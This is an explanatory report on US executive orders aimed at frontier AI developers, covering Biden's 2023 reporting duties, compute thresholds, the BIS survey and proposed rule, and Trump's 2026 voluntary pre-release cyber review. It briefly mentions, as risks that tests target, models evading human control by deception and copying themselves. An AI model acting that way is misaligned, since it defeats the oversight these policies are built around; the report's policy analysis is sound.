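# US executive orders on AI developers: what they require, how companies have responded, and whether they hold

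## What can an executive order require of an AI company?

An executive order is a written instruction from the president of the United States to federal agencies. Since October 2023, Joe Biden and Donald Trump have used such orders to influence the companies that build AI. They have sought reports on the models that companies train, limits on what foreign customers can do with American computing power and data, terms for selling AI to the government, and early access to new models. The orders matter most to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. How much an order can require of these companies depends on its legal basis, and several of the AI orders require nothing of them.

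### Where an order gets its force

Presidents have issued executive orders since George Washington, and courts and lawyers accept the practice as part of the office, although the Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, explains that an order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated, usually by statute.

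Article II puts the president at the head of the executive branch. That position lets the president direct a cabinet secretary but, in general, not a private company. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* quotes a House committee that wrote in 1957 that orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly", because a president has authority over individual citizens only where the Constitution or a statute grants it.

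The AI orders address their instructions to agencies and officials. Even Biden's order of October 2023, the most demanding of them, imposes its reporting requirement through an official: "the Secretary of Commerce shall require" companies to report (Federal Register, 2023). Trump's order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives a long series of instructions with deadlines of 30 or 60 days, all of them to agencies or officials.

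The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency, is a partial exception. Under IEEPA, a president can forbid private dealings in the order itself, as sanctions orders regularly do, though the order's legal force still comes from the statute. The AI orders that rely on IEEPA instead tell an agency to write rules, which is slower.

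A company that ignores an executive order therefore risks breaching the statute, regulation or contract that an agency uses to carry it out, but ignoring the order is not in itself an offence.

Before the president signs an order, the White House budget office normally collects comments from the agencies concerned, and the Justice Department then checks the draft for form and legality. John F. Kennedy set this procedure in 1962. Presidents have skipped these steps on important orders, and Richards finds no legal consequence for doing so. Three days after the June 2026 order, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11. Whether a document is called an order or a memorandum matters little, because both need a source of legal power and a later president can generally revoke either.

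### Four channels from the president to a developer

An executive order can require AI companies to give the government information if it relies on a statute that allows such demands. In 2023, Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defence. His order told the Secretary of Commerce to use the powers Congress had given the president under the Act to collect reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health. The reports had to include, among other things, the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing in which people or programs try to make a model fail or cause harm.

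The section of the order that created this duty names no penalty for refusal, but section 705 of the DPA makes it a crime to wilfully withhold information that the government has properly demanded. The punishment is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it, after which further refusal is contempt. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prospect of a criminal conviction or a contempt ruling would probably concern it.

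An executive order can *restrict exports or foreign transactions* by limiting whom a company may deal with abroad or by setting conditions on those dealings. The same 2023 order relied on IEEPA, and on an emergency over malicious cyber activity that Barack Obama had declared in 2015, to reach companies that rent out computing power. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. No provider had to file such a report until the department finished a rule.

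Violating a rule issued under IEEPA can bring a civil penalty of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Export controls on goods such as advanced chips rest mainly on a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also lets the government take away a violator's right to export.

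An executive order can set conditions for government contracts. The government is a large customer, and a president can tell agencies what to buy. In July 2025 Trump signed an order that keeps the government from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies carry out the order by adding a term to their contracts for language models.

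A company that dislikes a federal contract term can decline to sell to the government and still sell to everyone else. If it signs and then fails to comply, the agency can end the contract, and the July 2025 order directs agencies to make the vendor pay for taking the system out of service. How much these terms influence a developer therefore depends on how much it wants federal business.

The government can seek a voluntary agreement when no statute compels a company and no contract is on offer, as it does in the June 2026 order. The order covers "covered frontier models", which are models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the organisations chosen to receive it ahead of wider release. Under section 3(c) of the Federal Register text, this part of the order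 cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models.

A developer that refuses to take part in the review breaks no law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review could therefore have gaps if major developers stay away. It also says that a company deciding whether to participate weighs the chance of closer security work with defence and civilian agencies against the chance of harder questions about its model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results.

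Developers may consider more than what the law requires. According to the same analysis, the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that knows this may feel pressure to comply when the same administration makes a request.

### The agencies that carry the orders out

Because orders work through agencies, much depends on which agency a president picks. Two important ones are in the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and industry surveys, so it is the natural choice to run compulsory reporting. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and guidance and does not police companies. NIST also houses the federal AI testing centre, which examines frontier models. The centre was first called the AI Safety Institute, then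 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now called CAISSI. It has relied on agreements with developers for access to their models. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier company.

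The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under the June 2026 order, its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal systems and helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. CISA can issue binding directives to federal agencies, but not to AI developers.

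The Justice Department reviews draft orders, prosecutes crimes, defends the government in court and writes the rules under some IEEPA orders. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, coordinates draft orders. It also tells agencies how to buy and use technology, which makes it the main author of contract conditions.

In 2023 Biden gave the central tasks to the Commerce Department, with NIST writing the guidance on red-teaming. In 2026 Trump instead gave the decisive judgement to the NSA and had the lead departments consult NIST. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift over this period from AI safety (such as whether a model acts in line with human values) to AI security (such as protection against cyberattack).

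### The main orders since 2023

The White House lists Trump's AI orders on its AI.gov page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. In early October 2026 the list had thirteen entries, two of them from Trump's first term. Several deal with subjects like school education, childhood cancer research and permits for data centres, and require nothing of developers as such. The table below leaves those out and adds Trump's renaming order of September 2026 and two orders by Biden.

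| Date | Order | Channel | What it asks of developers | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Oct 2023 | 14110, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI | Demand for information (DPA); foreign transactions (IEEPA) | Reports on training, security and red-teaming; reports from cloud providers on foreign customers | Revoked 20 Jan 2025 |
| 28 Feb 2024 | 14117, on bulk sensitive personal data | Foreign transactions (IEEPA) | Limits on giving "countries of concern" access to Americans' data | In force, through a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 |
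| 20 Jan 2025 | 14148, Initial Rescissions | None | Nothing; revokes order 14110 | In force |
| 23 Jan 2025 | 14179, Removing Barriers to American Leadership in AI | None | Nothing; tells agencies to review what they did under order 14110 | In force |
| 23 July 2025 | 14319, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government | Government contract | Language models sold to agencies must meet standards of truthfulness and neutrality | In force |
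| 23 July 2025 | 14320, Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack | Voluntary agreement | An invitation to propose AI export packages for federal support | In force |
| 24 Nov 2025 | 14363, Launching the Genesis Mission | Voluntary agreement | No duty; companies may join an Energy Department research programme | In force |
| 11 Dec 2025 | 14365, National Policy Framework for AI | None | Nothing; its targets are state AI laws | In force |
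| 2 June 2026 | 14409, Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security | Voluntary agreement | Early government access to covered frontier models | In force; framework due by 1 Aug 2026 |
| 29 Sept 2026 | 14434, Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence | None | Nothing; changes the wording of federal documents | In force; draft definition due by 28 Nov 2026 |

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order in January 2025 through order 14148, along with many others. That order is easy to confuse with order 14179, issued three days later. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) describes order 14179 as the one that ended Biden's AI policy.

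Only two of the ten orders rest on a statute that can compel a developer to act, and Biden signed both. Where Trump's orders have addressed developers, they have relied on purchasing and consent. The current administration has also used compulsion, as the suspension of Anthropic's model shows, but not through the June 2026 order's review process.

### The renaming order of 29 September 2026

The most recent order in the table places no duty on companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that it requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The legal meaning stays the same because the order uses the definition of AI already in federal law. It exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive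 Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, gives the order's number as 14434.

Trump's order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence and advise on whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The order cannot change the statutory definition itself, but if Congress adopted a broader or narrower one, laws that depend on the term could apply to different companies. Mills expects some difficulty for government contractors, who will have to use one set of terms with the federal government and another under state and international rules.

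Some of the confusion about this order arises because, on the same day, the leaders of six companies (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement, which Mills calls the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The two documents are separate, and *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats them that way. The companies made their promises that day in the accord, which has no legal enforcement mechanism.

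Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes it as a four-member team under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that will coordinate federal work on AI. This coordination gives the government no new power over developers. To compel a developer to act, the Force would need to work through an agency that has a statute or contract to enforce.

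## What did the 2023 order make developers report?

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is the only AI order from him or Trump between 2023 and early October 2026 that tried to compel developers to report on their models. The reporting duties fill one of its 36 pages in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to put them into effect. The department sent out one survey and proposed a permanent rule, but had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

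### Who had to report, and on what

Section 4.2(a) applied to companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", a potential dual-use foundation model. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data without human labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and work across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose serious risks, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

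A model with safeguards could still meet the definition. For example, a chatbot that refused to discuss nerve agents counted if the underlying model could give useful help with them. This seems sensible, because people who obtain the weights can often train the model to stop refusing.

Developers had to keep the government informed, "on an ongoing basis", about:

- any current or planned work to train, develop or produce such models, including the physical and cyber defences that protect the training process from sophisticated attackers
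- who owns the model weights, who possesses them, and how the company protects them
- how the model performed in red-teaming, and what the company did to meet its safety objectives, such as changes that improved the test results

One company can own a model's weights while another possesses them, for instance when a developer keeps its weights on a cloud company's machines. Whoever possesses the weights can run the model, so a government worried about theft needs to know both who owns them and who possesses them.

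The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. A large computing cluster meant a group of linked machines powerful enough to train a frontier model. The requirement applied to individuals as well as companies, even if they trained no models themselves.

Section 4.2 required companies to report red-teaming results but not to run the tests, so the duty was narrower than some officials made it sound. A developer that had never tested for biological risks, for example, had no results to send. Biden told NIST to write guidance on testing, and reports would follow that guidance once it existed. Until then, a company had to report the results of any red-teaming it had already done on whether its model made it easier for non-state groups to develop or use biological weapons, could find and exploit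 software flaws, could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or could copy or spread itself.

The section also did not allow the Commerce Department to hold back a model that did badly. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar". But the order set no such bar. It required companies to report information, and the government would have needed a separate legal power to do anything more.

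### The thresholds

Companies had to report planned work, but nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists, so they needed a test they could apply in advance. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to write one, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, and set interim thresholds to use until then. These thresholds count computing operations, each a single addition or multiplication. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed revised thresholds in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

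| Trigger | Order's interim threshold, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Same figure, left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training; machines in a single data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second | More than 10^20 operations per second; machines linked at over 300 gigabits per second, with no single-site condition |

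The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. The order doesn't explain the difference, but models trained on DNA or protein sequences are usually much smaller than chatbots, and their subject matter is directly relevant to biological weapons, one of the dangers in the order's definition.

A cluster just large enough to be reportable could train a model at the reporting threshold in a matter of weeks. Running at its theoretical maximum, it would perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Training runs in practice get well below the maximum. At a third of it, the same job would take about five weeks.

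To see which side of the line a model falls on, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

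For a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) and 2 × 10^13 training tokens (20 trillion), the rule gives 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so its developer had to report. A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens needs 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is under the threshold. Its developer would have to train it on nearly three times as much text to cross the threshold.

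Whether a model must be reported can depend on how its operations are counted. Computers often perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one combined step. If a developer counted each combined step as one operation, the trillion-parameter model would total only 6 × 10^25 and fall below the reporting threshold. BIS specified in a note to its proposal that a combined step counts as two operations.

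### What a compute threshold misses

Computing power is a useful measure because a company can estimate it before training begins and an official can check the arithmetic. But the order was concerned with dangerous abilities, and computing power can become a less accurate proxy for them.

One cause is better training methods. If researchers found a way to train the trillion-parameter model with a third of the computing power, training would take 4 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would have nothing to report even though the model could do everything it did before. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which passes on much of the large model's skill using a fraction of the computing power.

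Models also become more capable after training, when users give them better tools or more time to reason. BIS proposed defining training as any process in which a model uses computing power to learn from data. That would include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks, but not the computing a finished model uses to work through a problem. Biden's order counted all the computing that went into a model, whereas the BIS proposal counted a "training run" and didn't make clear whether a company had to add up several runs on the same model.

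A single computing threshold also does not reflect a model's purpose. The general threshold would exclude a system of 3.6 × 10^25 operations that specialises in breaking into computer networks, but include a larger, harmless one. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. Trump's June 2026 order uses a classified measure of cyber capability instead.

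These weaknesses are serious in a measure of danger, but they matter less in a rule that only requires companies to answer questions, since a harmless model caught by mistake means some paperwork for its developer. The bigger problem is a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and the order addressed it by directing the Commerce Secretary to update the thresholds regularly. In September 2024 BIS left the threshold for general models unchanged. It noted that 10^26 operations still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the duty then applied mostly to models that companies were planning or training.

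### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, spoke about it the same day at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, she said companies would have to inform the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. She did not say when this would start or what the government might do with the information.

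On 29 January, a White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), said the task was complete and that agencies had used the DPA to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". It did not mention a survey or name a company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the details in September, in its proposed rule. Its press release about the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called the exercise a "pilot survey". Recipients had to answer, but the survey was a pilot in that BIS was testing a method it hoped to make permanent.

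The questionnaire does not appear to be public. The best evidence of its contents is a comment on the proposed rule, *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 member companies. SIIA asked BIS to allow more open-ended answers to certain survey questions, and its complaints suggest what those questions were.

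One set of survey questions seems to have been about pausing a model's development or deployment. SIIA replied that it would often make more sense to ask whether the company had put the right safety measures in place. Another set was apparently about outside evaluators, who SIIA said provide valuable evidence but usually cannot judge whether a model is fit to deploy. The survey also collected scores on a set of benchmarks (standard tests of general performance) and asked about evaluations of dangerous capabilities. SIIA thought the science of these evaluations was too new for fixed questions.

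If this reconstruction is right, BIS asked about pauses and outside evaluators, which Section 4.2 of Biden's order does not mention. Such questions concern how a company makes decisions, which a list of test results would not show.

### Who answered, and with what

Some companies answered the survey. In September 2024 BIS wrote that it had "collected information" through it, and it made provision for companies that had already submitted complete replies. The number and names of these companies remain unknown. BIS estimated only that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at that time. A lower bound of zero is strange nearly eight months after a mandatory survey. One explanation is that the survey also went to companies that were still planning such models. BIS may also have wanted to avoid revealing what it had learned.

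The legal basis for the secrecy is Section 705 of the DPA, which bars the government from disclosing information it collects this way unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

Outsiders have sought the records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government documents. In *AFPF v. Dept of Commerce* (2024), the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, sought internal records about how the department was carrying out section 4.2. The group sued on 10 January 2024, before the survey went out, so its request could not have covered the companies' answers. In *AI disclosures* (2024), Holmes asked NIST for everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic or any other company had sent under the section. NIST sent one reply, but the public file lists the request as awaiting a response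 and contains no company reports. The companies Holmes named are plausible respondents, but the request is not evidence that any of them reported.

This leaves a large gap in the record of the only compulsory reporting scheme presidents have tried on frontier developers. Without the replies, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether the survey gave officials red-team results they did not already have, or whether anyone acted on them.

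### The rule that BIS proposed

The survey reached only the companies that BIS knew about. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required companies to report without being contacted first. The rule covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. BIS counted universities and research centres as companies.

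Anyone in this group who was conducting a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months, would have had to notify BIS by email each quarter, by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. If the developer of the trillion-parameter model intended to start training in September, it would have had to declare the run by 15 April, because the April notice covered plans up to 15 October.

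BIS would then have sent questions, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer them. The developer would have had 14 days to correct any answers BIS found incomplete and seven days to clarify others, with extensions to the seven-day limit on request. Once the developer had no more reportable activity, it would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

The questions would have covered the subjects in Biden's order: training, security, weights and red-teaming. BIS added a category for "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models and for activities or risks that raised national security concerns. This category would have allowed BIS to ask about almost anything related to safety. The proposal presents it as required by section 4.2(a), but it is not in the order's list.

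Because the DPA concerns industry's ability to support the national defence, BIS had to explain how AI models related to defence. It argued that defence suppliers would build the models into military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know how many companies were making the models, whether they worked reliably and whether they could withstand cyberattack. BIS said the government also needed warning of what an adversary might do with them. The rule lapsed before any court decided whether the Act authorised it.

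### What the comments asked for

BIS accepted comments on the proposal until 11 October 2024. The main trade groups wanted less frequent reporting and wanted the government to protect the information better, but they did not ask BIS to drop the proposal.

BIS had estimated that the survey would take respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two working weeks for one person every quarter. SIIA said its members' experience suggested it would take considerably longer. CCIA (2024), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, called the figure a vast underestimate. Both groups asked that companies report once or twice a year, and CCIA wanted them to have 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, argued that BIS had not justified a quarterly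 schedule and asked for an annual one.

A few hundred hours of work, or even several times that, seems a small burden for companies of this size. BIS described all the companies above the thresholds as well-resourced technology companies. Timing is also a reason for more frequent reports, because a large training run can take only a few months and an annual report might reach BIS after the model was already in use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, proposed in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) tying the schedule to the typical length of large training runs, with extra reports whenever something significant and unexpected happened.

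The industry groups had a stronger point about security. BIS planned to receive notices by email, although the rule concerned some of the industry's most valuable secrets, including how companies protect their weights. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately gives no protection if an intruder can read the inbox. It suggested a secure portal like one CISA already ran for software suppliers. SIIA and CCIA also wanted BIS to settle whether the reports would be exempt from FOIA requests.

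Both associations also asked BIS to adopt a consistent method of counting computing power, and pointed to principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had agreed on since the January survey. CCIA said the term "training run" was too vague and asked for a list of activities that would not count as one. It also asked BIS to let a company simply confirm that a model or cluster was still operating if it had not changed since the company's last report.

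The Americans for Prosperity Foundation wanted the whole rule withdrawn. Its October 2024 comment said the rule abused a Korean War-era law, would burden developers and would put their proprietary information at risk. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise the requirements explicitly, which would have given them firmer legal ground.

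Some supporters thought BIS had asked for too little. *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called for fuller quarterly reports on red-teaming and safety practices. The institute also wanted a registry to track large collections of chips and a confidential channel for employees to contact the government. The channel addressed a weakness in BIS's plan, under which the agency would have learned only what companies officially told it.

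The law firm Hinckley Allen expected a final rule "in the coming months" in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, but BIS never issued one. A proposed rule is not binding, so no developer ever had to file a quarterly notice.

### What ended in January 2025, and what survived

Trump revoked order 14110 on the day he returned to office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled together, most of them unrelated to technology. The stated reasons concern diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation, and AI appears only in the title of order 14110.

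The revocation removed the instruction to the Commerce Secretary to require reports, along with the interim thresholds, but did not by itself cancel everything that agencies had done in response. Three days later Trump issued order 14179, published as the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under the old order, and to identify any that might conflict with a new policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance".

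Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. The option to propose matters because an agency generally has to go through rulemaking again to cancel a finished regulation. Trump told agencies to grant every available exemption while such changes were pending. He also gave OMB 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

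In early 2025 the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* reported that lawyers were still assessing the revocation's full effect. There was little to undo in the reporting duties, because BIS had finished its survey but not its rule. If BIS had completed the rule in 2024, the duty to report would probably have remained law after the revocation until BIS repealed it, although the exemptions might have left it with little effect.

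Several things outlasted the order, including the emergency over malicious cyber activity, on which Biden had based his plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers. Trump confirmed that the emergency remained in effect in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* confirms that NIST's testing centre, which did not depend on section 4.2, also continued.

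BIS also kept its power to conduct surveys, which did not come from Biden's AI order. In the proposed rule, BIS traced that power to the DPA itself and to order 13603, which Barack Obama signed in 2012 and Trump left off his list of revocations. BIS also had standing clearance from the White House budget office to survey critical industries at the request of defence and security agencies. By its own account of its powers, BIS could therefore send frontier developers another mandatory questionnaire without a new executive order.

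## What does the June 2026 order ask for before a model is released?

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to let the government examine covered frontier models, meaning those with advanced hacking abilities, before sharing them with outside organisations. Taking part is voluntary. The order left the details to a framework, which agencies finished in August 2026 and the White House has kept secret.

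### Why Trump issued the order

Less than a year and a half after revoking Biden's reporting requirements, Trump asked developers for early access to their models, mainly because AI had become good at hacking. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, traces the order to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Mythos could find flaws in existing code that an attacker might use to break into sensitive systems. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Anthropic and the administration first tried to restrict access to Mythos, but experts quickly realised that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar tools or would soon have them.

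Restricting one model would therefore gain only a little time, which the government could use to repair its own systems and get the new models to defenders before attackers had anything as good. Section 2 of the order deals mostly with the government's own systems, and the review in section 3 is meant to help defenders elsewhere. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) gives a similar justification: the new models can find unknown flaws, write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and carry out complex operations with little human help.

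The administration had begun to change course before the order. In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. For this reason, *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the order as largely extending existing industry practice to more federal agencies.

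### The signing that Trump called off

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and the White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and crypto, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead.

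Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites a less flattering explanation from Politico, which reported that the top chief executives could not come and planned to send deputies. Days earlier, Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to go further and require testing of advanced models. A group in the administration that reportedly included the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the order signed.

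Trump signed the order privately twelve days later. Gizmodo had printed the leaked May draft in full, and Pompilio calls the two texts "nearly identical" in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identifies two notable differences. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order cut this to 30 (some industry officials had wanted 14). The signed order also has the agencies consult the Commerce Secretary through the head of NIST, whereas the draft named only the head of NIST.

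The final order retreats less from the draft than some press accounts suggest. The draft was already voluntary and contained the same clause against mandatory licensing, word for word, though The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* refers to "90-day mandatory testing" in it. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, judged the final text a minor win for the technology industry. The government still sets the standard and helps choose the partners.

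The shorter window makes the review more practical. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would have about six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, but only about two if each took 30.

### From the benchmark to the trusted partners

Under Section 3, the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) had 60 days to build a test and design the voluntary framework. They were to consult NIST, Trump's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

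The test is a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities". The order does not describe the process, but a benchmark of this kind would typically give a model software with known flaws and measure how often it finds them and writes a working exploit. The order does not mention biological or chemical weapons, which were central to Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model, so it would not cover a model that excelled at designing pathogens but was poor at hacking.

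The agencies also have to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Under the Federal Register text, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Read strictly, that phrase covers only where to set the threshold, and the order does not name the official who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. BGR and other readers think the NSA director makes the final decision on both. The drafters probably meant this, since the section doesn't assign the second decision to anyone else.

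Developers could apply Biden's computing threshold before training a model, but they can't apply a test of ability that early, and they may not even have seen the test this order uses. The order tells agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", while the White House goes further and describes the benchmark as something companies can use to assess their own models. The framework therefore starts by letting a developer ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.

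If it does, the developer can give the government access, subject to terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The order does not explain what officials should do with the model while they have access, or what happens if they find it dangerous. The draft did not answer the second question either, and Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal story from the day before the cancelled signing, that the order would postpone it. Officials can urge a company to add safeguards or delay release, but section 3 gives them no power to require either.

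The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. Early access is supposed to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. A bank that receives a powerful model before criminals do can use it to find and fix flaws in its own software. Beyond stating that purpose, the order has no criteria for who can be a partner, how many there should be or how long their early access should last.

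### What the 30 days come before

Under the order, the 30-day window closes when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", not when it plans to release the model to the public. The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner.

Many press accounts place the window at a different point. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) places it before public release, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) places it before models are "released more broadly".

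Counting the 30 days back from the release to partners, rather than from the public release, can give the government access weeks earlier. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public on 29 October. Under the order's wording, the government could have access from 1 September, 58 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release, its access would start on 29 September, two days before the partners got the model. Officials would then have almost no time to use what they had learned to help choose the partners.

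Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that gave the government a model for three days would be within the order's terms. Section 3 does not require the company to delay a release because officials have not finished. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify potential risks.

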